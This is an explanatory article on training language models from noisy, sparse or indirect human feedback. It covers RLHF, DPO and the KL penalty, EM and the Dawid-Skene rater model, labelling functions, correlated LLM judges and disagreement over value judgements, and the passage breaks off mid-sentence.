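# Learning from weak or partial human feedback on model outputs

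## What are weak and partial feedback?

Companies that build large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots, train them partly on people's judgements of their output. A rater is anyone whose judgement is used in that training, whether a paid annotator or an ordinary user. Training can't treat these judgements as complete and exact, because raters hurry and judge only a few of the outputs they see, and many show what they think only by what they click, copy or type next. Weak feedback is noisy, sparse or indirect, so it only partly reveals what the rater thinks of an output. Partial feedback covers only some outputs, or only one side of the judgement, as when an app offers a like button but no dislike button.

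Two families of methods deal with such data. One treats the rater's real judgement as a latent variable (one that can't be observed directly) and estimates it from the recorded feedback. Its main tool is expectation-maximisation (EM), which statisticians have used since the 1970s. The other, preference-based training, collects choices between two outputs and fits the model to them. Each relies on an assumption about how a rater's opinion becomes recorded feedback.

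### One answer, seven traces

A tenant asks a chatbot whether her lease lets her sublet a room, and it answers that she can with the landlord's written consent. Suppose she thinks the answer is correct but too curt. What feedback might the developer receive?

Unpaired feedback is a judgment of one output by itself, such as a star rating or a thumbs-up. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a rating as a function from an output to a number in a fixed set, and its experiments use the whole numbers from 1 to 10. People can use the same scale differently. If a tenant likes a model's output but finds it a little curt, she could give it four stars out of five, while another tenant with the same opinion might give it three. If she can only choose thumbs-up or thumbs-down, a thumbs-up won't record her reservation about curtness.

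If an app shows a user two answers side by side and she picks one, the developer gets a comparison. She only has to decide which answer is better, without scoring either one. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback on generated text, describes rankings as easier to collect than scores, and scores as poorly suited to distinguishing outputs of similar quality. But her choice would look the same whether both answers were excellent or both were useless.

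A user might edit a model's answer before forwarding it to a flatmate. *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025) classes such an edit as corrective feedback, which it distinguishes from guidance, where a person volunteers instructions, critiques or demonstrations. Users can also give feedback in their next message. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) adopts a scheme that counts a reply as feedback if it praises the answer or shows dissatisfaction in one of four ways: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and correcting it, or asking for missing information. A reply that only moves on to the next question does not count.

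The user might copy the sentence about consent into an email. Copying is implicit feedback, which is behaviour that a developer treats as a judgement even though the user didn't mean it as one. She may have copied the sentence because she trusted it, or to ask a lawyer whether it was wrong. She may well just close the window and leave no trace beyond the conversation.

### Noise, sparsity and indirectness

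Feedback is noisy when the recorded verdict can differ from the judgement it should express. In an early study of language models, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had people pick the best of four short texts. On two of the tasks, positive-sounding story continuations and summaries of online posts, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random picking. They agreed with the labellers they had hired 38% of the time on the continuations and 46% on the summaries. As Ziegler and colleagues point out, such questions have no unambiguous right answer, especially when the texts are similar, so a raw agreement rate reflects both mistakes and honest differences of taste.

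Sparsity means that few outputs receive any feedback. For example, users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to add a heart, called a "Love Reaction". *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta, 2025), which used these reactions for training, reports that about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive one.

Those hearts are also indirect feedback, because whether a user leaves one depends on more than the quality of the reply. They cluster in companionship chats, recommendations and personal writing, and users often leave one to end a conversation warmly. The model that Han and colleagues trained to predict hearts sometimes gave low scores to valid refusals, because people seldom reward a refusal even when it is right.

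The heart is also partial, since it has no opposite, so a single signal can have all three weaknesses at once. Han and colleagues labelled a reply 1 if it had received a heart and 0 otherwise, so a reply that someone loved but didn't heart got the same label as one that someone hated. They then raised the share of hearts to 10% of a million training examples. Going from 0.1% to 10% multiplies the odds of a heart by about 111, so the resulting scores are useful for ranking replies but far too high to be read as probabilities.

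Paid annotators' comparisons look much better by these standards, because the annotators deliberately judge every item in the batch. But whether feedback is weak depends on whose opinion the developer wants to know. Han and colleagues argue that experts following a company's guidelines may not represent the priorities of everyday users. If the developer wants to know the users' judgement, an annotator's choice is indirect evidence of it too.

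Developers therefore mix sources, though Ziegler and colleagues relied on best-of-four choices alone in 2019. Meta's 2025 system combined users' heart reactions with two sets of annotators' comparisons, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Its developers also considered thumbs-up and thumbs-down, but chose hearts partly because they correlated most closely with users coming back. A rise of ten percentage points in a user's first-day heart ratio was associated with 8% higher odds of activity in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This is only a correlation, and returning to an app is an imperfect sign that its answers were good. *HelpSteer3* (2025) used a more laborious method, collecting annotators' written critiques of responses and edits that applied those critiques.

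### Notation

Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for an output, $v$ for the rater's hidden judgement of that output and $f$ for the feedback the developer observes. *Bridging the Gap* treats feedback as a function that takes an input and one or more outputs and returns $f$, and concedes that this simplifies matters, because different people give contradictory feedback on the same text. A probability handles the contradiction better. The feedback model

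$$p(f \mid v, \text{rater})$$

is the probability that a given rater, holding judgement $v$, leaves trace $f$. "No reaction" is one of the values $f$ can take. For a comparison, $v$ stands for the pair of judgements on the two outputs.

Feedback is noisy when $f$ varies although $v$ stays fixed. It is sparse when "no reaction" has a probability near 1 whatever $v$ is. It is indirect when $f$ also depends on other circumstances, such as whether the chat was about to end. A feedback model that omits these circumstances will lead to wrong inferences about $v$.

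Suppose users who like an answer press thumbs-up 2% of the time, and users who dislike it do so 0.5% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a thumbs-up multiplies the odds that the user liked the answer by four. The absence of a thumbs-up multiplies those odds by 0.98/0.995, or about 0.985, so it provides almost no information. A rater's reliability is the probability that the recorded verdict matches the judgement behind it. It summarizes a feedback model in one number.

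### The policy, the reward model and the KL penalty

The model in training is called the policy. For each prompt $x$, it gives a probability distribution over outputs $y$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$. An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the probability of an output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed earlier version of the policy. A reward model $r(x,y)$ is a separate model that predicts, as a single number, how highly people would rate $y$ as an answer to $x$.

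Training raises the expected reward but charges for distance from the reference model:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The second term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence. This divergence is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over outputs the policy produces, and it is zero when the two models agree. The developer sets the coefficient $\beta$, which multiplies the divergence. An output that the policy produces ten times as often as the reference model adds $\beta \ln 10$, about $2.3\beta$, to the penalty whenever it occurs.

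Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the penalty. It keeps the outputs varied, and in their style tasks it also preserved coherence and relevance, which they had not asked the labellers to assess. The most important reason for weak feedback is that the penalty stops the policy from moving far outside the range of text where the reward model is valid. Raters have judged only a small sample of outputs, so the reward for text outside that sample is a guess.

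This maximisation has an exact solution, which Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive from the economics of choice:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}.$$

The best policy is the reference model with each output's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. The denominator $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Nobody can compute it for a real LLM because the sum runs over every possible text, so developers approximate the best policy by trial and correction.

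### Bradley-Terry, RLHF and DPO

To get a reward model out of comparisons, a developer needs a rule that connects scores with choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that the rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. If the two outputs have equal scores, the rater prefers each one half the time. The rater prefers the higher-scoring output 73% of the time if its score is 1 point higher, and 95% of the time if it is 3 points higher.

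Zeng and colleagues derive the Bradley-Terry formula from a model in which the rater perceives each output's reward plus a random error and chooses the output with the larger total. If the errors are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the formula follows exactly. It assumes that the rater judges all outputs on one consistent scale, so that any two can be ranked and her underlying preferences never run in a circle, and that she errs only through fresh random noise. Such a rater makes most of her mistakes on pairs with similar rewards. The formula does not fit someone who always clicks the left-hand answer without reading, because when the order is shuffled he is wrong half the time, however large the gap in reward. In the notation above, Bradley-Terry is a feedback model that omits "rater", because it uses the same curve for everyone.

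The formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding 5 to the reward of every answer to one prompt leaves each predicted choice unchanged. Zeng and colleagues note that, as a result, no single reward function fits comparison data best until someone sets the reward of one reference output to a fixed value. The tenant's choice of the longer answer ranks it above the shorter one but doesn't show whether either was good.

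Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the formula in two stages, normally after the developer has trained the model to imitate example answers. In the first stage the developer fits the reward model to comparisons between a preferred output $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, by minimising the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

The reward model's loss is small when it scores the preferred output well above the other. In the second stage, the policy writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the score minus the KL penalty. RLHF assumes that the rater chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model, and that her choices among old outputs predict what she would think of the new ones that training produces.

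The second assumption can fail, and Ziegler and colleagues tested a remedy. They trained a 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2 using people's choices between outputs, because people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores. In one variant, they kept collecting choices on the policy's outputs as it changed, and refitted the reward model each time. For summaries of online posts, labellers preferred this variant's output 71% of the time over that of a policy trained with a reward model fitted once at the start. The extra collection made no real difference on the simpler style tasks.

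*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, DPO for short, that does away with the separate reward model. The derivation starts from the exact solution for $\pi^*$ and solves it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another, and the incomputable $Z(x)$ goes with it. Putting the difference into the reward-model loss gives a loss on the policy alone:

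$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Minimising the DPO loss makes preferred outputs more likely relative to rejected ones, compared with the reference model. Like RLHF, DPO assumes that raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. In its basic form, it also uses a fixed set of comparisons, so raters don't judge the new outputs that the policy learns to produce during training.

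### Expectation-maximisation in general form

Bradley-Terry models noise with one fixed curve. If raters differ in care, or if users react to some kinds of answer more than to others, the feedback model has its own unknown parameters $\psi$, which might include each rater's error rate and the share of outputs that are good. The judgements $v$ are also unknown. If we knew the judgements, we could estimate the error rates by counting, and if we knew the error rates, we could use Bayes' rule to compute the probable judgements. EM alternates between these two steps. *Maximum Likelihood from Incomplete Data via the EM Algorithm* (Dempster, Laird and Rubin, 1977) named the procedure and gave its general theory.

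Let $f$ now stand for all the feedback on record and $v$ for all the judgements behind it. The aim is to find the $\psi$ that makes the observed feedback most probable. Since nobody has seen $v$, the likelihood adds up every possibility for it:

$$\log p(f;\psi) = \log \sum_v p(f,v;\psi).$$

The logarithm of a sum is awkward to maximise. Mackey, Bryan and Li (2014), in *STATS 306B*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, get round it with a lower bound. Take any probability distribution $q(v)$ over the hidden judgements that gives weight to every possible $v$. Multiply and divide by it inside the sum, which then becomes an average under $q$. The logarithm is a concave function, and by Jensen's inequality the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms:

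$$\log p(f;\psi) \;\ge\; \sum_v q(v) \log \frac{p(f,v;\psi)}{q(v)} \;=\; L(q,\psi).$$

The gap between the two sides is the KL divergence from $q$ to $p(v \mid f;\psi)$, the distribution of the judgements given the feedback. It closes when the two distributions coincide. EM starts from some guess $\psi_1$ and repeats two steps:

- **E-step:** hold $\psi_t$ fixed and set $q_{t+1}(v) = p(v \mid f;\psi_t)$, which closes the gap. In practice this means computing, for each output, how probable each possible judgement is.
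- **M-step:** hold $q_{t+1}$ fixed and choose the $\psi_{t+1}$ that maximises $L(q_{t+1},\psi)$. This is ordinary model fitting, with each possible judgement weighted by its probability.

A short chain shows why the likelihood never falls:

$$\log p(f;\psi_t) = L(q_{t+1},\psi_t) \le L(q_{t+1},\psi_{t+1}) \le \log p(f;\psi_{t+1}).$$

The equality holds because the E-step closed the gap, the first inequality because the M-step maximised $L$, and the second because $L$ is always a lower bound.

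EM guarantees that the probability of the recorded clicks never falls from one iteration to the next. The judgements it infers from those clicks are reliable only as far as the feedback model is right. For example, if the model leaves out users' habit of ending a chat with a heart, EM will count those goodbyes as admiration. EM also typically stops at a local optimum, which may not be the highest likelihood possible, so practitioners run it from several random starting guesses and keep the best result.

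The M-step need not be complete either. Mackey and colleagues observe that the chain still holds for any $\psi$ with a higher $L$ than the last one, and this relaxed version is called generalised EM. Neal and Hinton, in *A View of the EM Algorithm*, treat both steps as maximising the same function in turn, and use this to justify incremental versions of EM. These shortcuts matter when refitting a neural network, because finding the exact maximum is infeasible and one takes a few gradient steps instead.

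## How can hidden class labels be recovered from unreliable raters?

Statisticians first applied EM to unreliable raters in cases where the hidden judgement is a class label, the category an item belongs to, such as "spam". They assumed that the category is the same for every rater, so each verdict is evidence about it. The simplest way to combine verdicts is a majority vote, which treats all raters as equally good. Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010) point out in *Learning From Crowds* that a group of novices who make the same mistake will then outvote a lone expert. Weighting raters by skill would help, but measuring their skill requires the true labels, which are unknown.

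### The Dawid-Skene model

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate the hidden labels and the raters' error rates together. Dawid and Skene intended the method for patient records. *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) reports that their data came from five anaesthetists who rated the same patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale.

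Write $v_i$ for the true class of item $i$ and $f_{ij}$ for the verdict of rater $j$ on it. A share $\rho_c$ of all items belongs to class $c$. Each rater has a table of error rates,

$$\alpha^{(j)}_{ck} = P(f_{ij}=k \mid v_i=c),$$

which gives the probability that rater $j$ records class $k$ when the truth is $c$. This table is the feedback model $p(f \mid v, \text{rater})$ written out in full. A harsh rater who rejects many correct answers but never lets a wrong one through has a lopsided table, and a single reliability figure would hide that.

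The model also assumes that raters err independently given the true class, so that one rater's mistake on an item gives no information about whether another rater made one. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) names this as the model's key assumption. It makes the probability of all the verdicts on one item a simple product, summed over the classes the item might belong to:

$$p(f_i) = \sum_c \rho_c \prod_j \alpha^{(j)}_{c f_{ij}}.$$

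The E-step computes the probability $\mu_{ic}$ that item $i$ belongs to class $c$, using the current error rates and Bayes' rule:

$$\mu_{ic} = \frac{\rho_c \prod_j \alpha^{(j)}_{c f_{ij}}}{\sum_{c'} \rho_{c'} \prod_j \alpha^{(j)}_{c' f_{ij}}}.$$

The M-step then re-estimates the class shares and the error rates by counting, with each of the $N$ items split between the classes according to those probabilities:

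$$\rho_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mu_{ic}, \qquad \alpha^{(j)}_{ck} = \frac{\sum_i \mu_{ic}\,\mathbf{1}[f_{ij}=k]}{\sum_i \mu_{ic}}.$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[f_{ij}=k]$ equals 1 if rater $j$ recorded class $k$ for item $i$ and 0 otherwise. If a rater skipped an item, the product omits that rater's factor, and that rater's sums omit the item.

### How one rater can outweigh two

Suppose three raters, A, B and C, label a chatbot's answers about leases good or bad based on whether they state the law correctly. Their current estimated accuracies are 0.9 for A and 0.6 for B and C, for both good and bad answers. Good and bad answers are equally common. On one answer, A votes good while B and C vote bad.

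If the answer is good, A is right and the other two are wrong, which has probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If it is bad, the votes have probability 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The even prior odds cancel, so "good" has probability 0.144/(0.144 + 0.036) = 0.80, and A's vote outweighs the majority. On a logarithmic scale, each vote has weight $\ln\frac{\text{accuracy}}{1-\text{accuracy}}$, which is 2.20 for A and 0.41 each for B and C. A rater who guesses at random has weight zero, and one who is usually wrong has negative weight, so their votes count as evidence for the opposite label.

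The M-step needs the whole batch. Say the raters have judged 100 answers, and their votes split like this:

| Votes | Answers | Probability that A is right |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 50 | 0.95 |
| A against B and C | 10 | 0.80 |
| B against A and C | 20 | 0.90 |
| C against A and B | 20 | 0.90 |

When each rater has a single accuracy, the M-step sets that accuracy to the average probability that the rater's verdicts were right. For A this average is about 0.92. Each answer on which A stood alone adds 0.80 to A's total and only 0.20 to B's and C's. B and C still rise to 0.70, because all three raters agreed on half the answers, more than the third expected under the old accuracies. With the new accuracies, the next E-step lowers the probability of "good" for the disputed answer to 0.68. Further rounds settle at accuracies of about 0.95 for A and 0.72 for B and C, and at a probability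 of 0.72 for the disputed answer.

EM reaches the same result without assuming at the start that A is more accurate. If it begins by treating the majority's verdicts as the truth, the first accuracy estimates for A, B and C are 0.90, 0.80 and 0.80, and the disputed answer has only a 0.36 probability of being good. That probability passes 0.5 at the fourth E-step and keeps rising. Dawid and Skene called the procedure "slow but sure". EM can single out A because A agrees with each of the others on 70 answers, while B and C agree with each other on only 60.

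### How many raters are enough?

Error rates are identifiable if unlimited data of this kind would determine them uniquely. With two classes and $R$ raters there are $2R+1$ unknowns, which are two error rates for each rater and the share of good items. The data are the frequencies of the $2^R$ possible voting patterns, of which $2^R-1$ are free because they must sum to one. Walter and Irwig compare the number of unknowns with the number of free frequencies. Two raters give 3 free frequencies for 5 unknowns, so their error rates can't be determined however many items they judge, unless the analyst fixes some of the unknowns by other means. Three raters give 7 free frequencies for 7 unknowns, and four give 15 for 9. Three raters are also the minimum when there are more than two classes.

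Walter and Irwig analyzed readings by three radiologists who checked the chest X-rays of 1,692 men employed in asbestos mines and mills for thickening of the lung lining. By maximum likelihood, they estimated that 5.4% of the men had thickening and that the readers missed 24%, 36% and 25% of those cases. Measuring each reader against the majority, which includes his own vote, gives misleadingly low miss rates of 15%, 25% and 16%. The E-step uses the maximum likelihood estimates to calculate the probability that each man has thickening. If only the first reader saw it, the probability is about 27%. If only the second reader saw it, the probability is about 6%, because he raised more false alarms.

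The standard errors on those miss rates were 11 to 17 percentage points, even with 1,692 men, because only about 90 of them had the condition. Estimates become less precise with more classes. The anaesthetists' four-point scale required estimating 60 error rates and 3 class shares, and Walter and Irwig warn that such estimates are likely to be very unstable except in very large samples. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) notes that the number of parameters grows with the number of raters times the square of the number of classes.

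Matching the counts is still no guarantee. Chen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data*, use a formula for three raters that shows why. Code good as $+1$ and bad as $-1$, and let $a_j$ be twice rater $j$'s accuracy minus one, so that a guesser has $a_j=0$. For raters who err independently, the average product of two raters' verdicts, $E_{jk}$, equals $a_j a_k$. It follows that

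$$|a_1| = \sqrt{\frac{E_{12}\,E_{13}}{E_{23}}}.$$

For the 100 answers above, the average product is 0.4 for A and B, 0.4 for A and C, and 0.2 for B and C. The formula gives $a_A = \sqrt{0.8} \approx 0.89$, or an accuracy of about 0.95, the value EM was approaching. But if C guesses at random, $E_{13}$ and $E_{23}$ are both zero and the formula reduces to 0/0, because C adds no information and there are effectively only two raters.

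The formula also leaves the sign of $a_1$ open. Swapping the labels "good" and "bad" and replacing the accuracies 0.95, 0.72 and 0.72 with 0.05, 0.28 and 0.28 leaves the probability of every voting pattern unchanged, so no number of votes can distinguish the original reading from the swapped one. The usual solution is to assume that raters beat chance on average, which starting EM from the majority vote does implicitly. Checked items also distinguish the two readings. If all three raters called an answer good and a lawyer confirms it, that confirmation is about 120 times more likely under the original reading than under the swapped one.

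### Fitting a classifier at the same time

The Dawid-Skene model ignores what the items contain. Raykar and colleagues, who wanted to detect cancer in medical images, replaced the fixed class share with a classifier's prediction $p_i$ from the features of image $i$. With two classes, the E-step becomes

$$\mu_i = \frac{a_i\,p_i}{a_i\,p_i + b_i(1-p_i)},$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the probabilities of the recorded verdicts if the image does or doesn't show cancer. The M-step updates the radiologists' error rates as before and refits the classifier to the probabilities $\mu_i$. Any classifier that accepts probabilistic labels will do. One that accepts only definite labels can take a probability of 0.8 as eight copies of the image labelled positive and two labelled negative.

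They first tested this on 2,115 regions of mammograms whose true status they knew from biopsies, with five simulated radiologists, two of them experts and three novices. They scored each classifier by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random malignant case above a random benign one. Training on majority votes gave 0.882, the joint method gave 0.913, and training on the biopsy results gave 0.915. In another simulation, the joint method gave 0.905, while estimating the labels before training the classifier gave 0.884.

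However, the simulated radiologists erred exactly as the model assumes. With four real radiologists and 75 breast lesions, the joint method raised the classifier's AUC from 0.828 to 0.879, but the recovered labels were hardly better than majority votes, with an AUC of 0.944 against 0.937.

### Programmed rules

Programs can supply labels as well as people. Ratner, De Sa and colleagues (2016), in *Data Programming*, asked users to write labelling functions, short programs that label an item or abstain. To find sentences stating that a gene causes a disease, one function might look the pair up in a database and another might search for a telling phrase. In the simplest version, function $j$ labels an item with probability $\beta_j$ and, if it does, is right with probability $\alpha_j$. The functions err independently given the true class, so this is a Dawid-Skene model with an added option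 to abstain. It assumes that abstaining doesn't depend on the class, which is plausible for a database with gaps but much less so for users who choose whether to click.

Ratner and colleagues fit the accuracies by maximum likelihood on unlabelled items, using gradient descent instead of EM. They then train a classifier on a noise-aware loss, which averages the ordinary loss over the possible true labels, weighting each label's loss by that label's probability.

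They also proved that, for a fixed set of functions, the error falls with the number of unlabelled items at the same rate as with hand-labelled ones. The proof assumes that the model of the functions is correct and that their outputs contain everything the features could reveal about the class. In experiments on extracting relations from text, the method beat labels from databases alone by an average of 2.34 points of F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall. Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017), in *Snorkel*, describe a later system built on the same idea. They report that subject experts who wrote functions built models 2.8 times faster, and improved predictive performance by an average of 45.5%, compared with seven hours of hand labelling.

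### Known noise rates and other imprecise labels

Often each item has only one verdict. The data then supply a single free frequency for three unknowns, so the error rates must come from elsewhere, such as a sample of checked items. If they are known, a developer can skip the latent labels and correct the loss. Natarajan and colleagues developed this approach in 2013. Let $e_1$ be the probability that a rater records a good answer as bad, and $e_0$ the probability that he records a bad answer as good. Write $\ell_{\text{good}}$ and $\ell_{\text{bad}}$ for the classifier's loss on an answer if its label were good or bad. When the recorded label is good, the corrected loss is

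$$\tilde\ell_{\text{good}} = \frac{(1-e_0)\,\ell_{\text{good}} - e_1\,\ell_{\text{bad}}}{1-e_0-e_1},$$

and when it is bad, the two classes and the two error rates trade places. Suppose the answer really is good. The rater records "good" with probability $1-e_1$ and "bad" with probability $e_1$, and averaging the two corrected losses with those weights leaves exactly $\ell_{\text{good}}$. The same holds for bad answers, so over many items the corrected loss matches the loss on clean labels.

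Correcting the loss for rater error increases its variance. With both error rates at 0.2, a recorded "good" counts as 1.33 times the loss for "good" minus 0.33 times the loss for "bad". At 0.45, the multipliers are 5.5 and 4.5, so a few wrong labels can change the result substantially. When the two rates sum to one, the labels carry no information and the formula divides by zero.

Sometimes feedback only narrows down the labels of a whole group, as when a reviewer reports that three of ten answers are wrong without saying which. *A General Framework for Learning from Weak Supervision* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) handles all such feedback with one expectation-maximization (EM) method. The E-step gives each labelling consistent with the report a probability proportional to its likelihood under the current classifier, and the M-step retrains the classifier on the resulting probabilities.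 A second term in the loss trains the classifier to make the report itself probable.

Listing every possible labelling quickly becomes impractical as the group grows, since even ten answers can contain three wrong ones in 120 ways. Chen and colleagues instead read the answers in order and track only the number of wrong ones so far. This takes four states, from zero to three, and the computation grows in proportion to the number of answers. Other kinds of report need different states but use the same calculation. Across 11 kinds of imprecise label, their method's average accuracy was 0.35 to 7.5 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier method.

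### Raters who share errors

The most fragile assumption in these models is that raters err independently. If A's accuracy stays at 0.9 and B's at 0.6, but C copies every verdict from B, all three agree on 58% of the answers and A disagrees with the other two on the remaining 42%. A Dawid-Skene model fits these frequencies perfectly with an accuracy of 0.58 for A and 1.00 for B and C. When A disagrees, the fitted model gives B and C a probability of 1 of being right, although they are right only 14% of the time, and more answers from the same raters would reinforce this error.

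Raters' errors tend to coincide, even though real raters rarely copy each other. Walter and Irwig expect clinicians with similar training to misclassify the same patients. They warn that these shared mistakes look like accuracy, so an independent rater may seem less skilful than the others. Differences in difficulty between items have a similar effect, because everyone gets the easy ones right. Raykar and colleagues concede that this applies to their own data, since almost every radiologist recognises an advanced cancer.

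A majority vote would also match B and C, but it doesn't estimate how reliable they are. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) describes majority voting as robust to a wrong model and the Dawid-Skene estimator as sensitive to one. Three raters leave no spare frequencies for checking the model. Four raters leave six, which is enough for a test of fit, though Walter and Irwig caution that the test may have little power and that a bad fit can have other causes.

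One response is to model the dependence. Ratner and colleagues let users declare that two labelling functions are similar, or that one fixes or reinforces another. *Learning the Structure of Generative Models without Labeled Data* (Bach, He and colleagues, 2017) estimates such links from the functions' outputs alone, which raised F1 by an average of 1.5 points in real applications. Its guarantee requires enough sources that are better than random. *Socratic Learning* (Varma, He and colleagues, 2016) addresses sources whose accuracy varies across the data. The method trains a classifier on the estimated labels, finds features that predict where the classifier disagrees with those labels, and gives each source a separate accuracy where those features occur. In the paper's image example, a rule based on the word "cruise" is much more accurate when there is sky in the background. Ignoring such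 subsets lowered F1 by up to 3.33 points.

These remedies have limits when nearly all the sources are alike. Developers now often use LLMs as judges in place of people, and Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine of them from seven model families. The judges had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli took the majority of 100 human annotators as the truth. The average correlation $\bar\phi$ between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent votes among $k$ judges:

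$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391} \approx 2.2.$$

The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and its best member on 71.8%, whereas independent judges with the same individual error rates should have reached about 94%. Dawid-Skene EM and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of such gaps. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible minority readings. If so, the panel is more accurate than its score suggests, but its votes are no more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a weaker correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. They recommend using trusted examples to choose a voting method before applying it to new data.

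Trusted examples are valuable because they measure a source's accuracy directly, without relying on its agreement with the others. Chen and colleagues (2021) show that with $m$ sources and $d$ overlooked dependencies, estimates from unlabelled data keep an error of order $d/m$ no matter how much more data is collected. An easy partial remedy is to apply the three-rater formula to every trio that includes a given source and take the median, so that a few trios with dependent members have little effect on the estimate.

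They tried this on 40,000 film reviews, with simple word-spotting rules as the sources. Estimating the rules' accuracies without any true labels gave an F1 score of 64.81, and the median correction raised it to 68.12. Using the true labels of 120 reviews gave 68.92. With 80 labelled reviews, combining both kinds of estimate gave 68.81, better than either alone.

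## How do hidden value judgements differ from hidden class labels?

In the Dawid-Skene model and its extensions, every item has one true class, so a rater who chooses another has made a mistake. That assumption suits tasks like reading X-rays and detecting spam. A value judgement, however, is how good a particular person or group considers an output, and two people can read the same chatbot answer with equal care and value it differently.

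### Six votes to four

Suppose ten raters compare two answers, A and B, and six prefer A. A class-label model treats "the better answer" as the hidden class. If the prior odds are even and every rater has an accuracy of 0.6, each vote for A multiplies the odds that A is better by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each vote for B divides them by 1.5. Four votes on each side cancel, leaving odds of 1.5² = 2.25, or a probability of 0.69 that A is better. If a thousand raters split 600 to 400, the odds become $1.5^{200}$, or about $10^{35}$ to 1, so under this model it is practically certain that A is better and that the 400 raters who preferred B are wrong.

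Suppose instead that nobody is wrong. Answer A uses legal terms, and B gives the same advice in plain words. The majority value A at 1 and B at 0.9. The minority can't follow A, so they value it at 0 and B at 1. The average values are

$$\bar v_A = 0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.60, \qquad \bar v_B = 0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 1 = 0.94.$$

Training the model to write like A makes its output slightly better for six people in ten and worthless to the other four. Collecting more votes only makes the class-label model's estimate more extreme.

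Using the averages means assuming that one person's 0.1 means the same as another's. Someone who rejects such comparisons between people could still defend the majority's choice, but that defence rests on a view about how to weigh people's interests and doesn't require anyone to have made a mistake.

Estimating a separate accuracy for each rater can make things worse. Suppose every pair in the batch has a technical answer and a plain one, and the same 400 people always choose the plain answer while the other 600 always choose the technical one. Starting from the majority vote, a Dawid-Skene model fits these choices perfectly by giving the 400 an accuracy of 0 and the 600 an accuracy of 1. A vote for a plain answer from any of the 400 then counts as conclusive evidence that the answer is worse.

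### Which assumptions fail

The example breaks the assumption that an item has the same class whoever looks at it. A value judgement depends on both the output $i$ and the rater $j$, so it is written $v_{ij}$ rather than $v_i$. The earlier methods need several verdicts on each hidden label, and separate value judgements don't provide them. If ten raters label 100 answers, a class-label model has 1,000 verdicts on 100 hidden labels, and it estimates each rater's error rate from the overlap. If every rater has a separate opinion of every answer, there are 1,000 hidden judgements with one verdict each. A disagreement between two raters is then no evidence that either made a mistake, unless the developer assumes something about how their opinions are related.

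Class-label methods also rely on verified answers. A biopsy can show which radiologist was right, and a lawyer can confirm what a lease allows, but nobody can look up whether an answer was too curt for a particular tenant. The developer can ask her again later to test whether she is consistent, but *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that consistency isn't enough. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every repeat test, even if the developer meant "emotionally supportive".

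The third casualty is the assumption that raters err independently. People who compare long texts in a hurry tend to look at the same cheap signs of quality. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists two of the resulting errors: longer answers look more helpful, and raters prefer fluent answers that are wrong. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models this with an extra factor for attention. The log-odds that a rater picks the first of two outputs are

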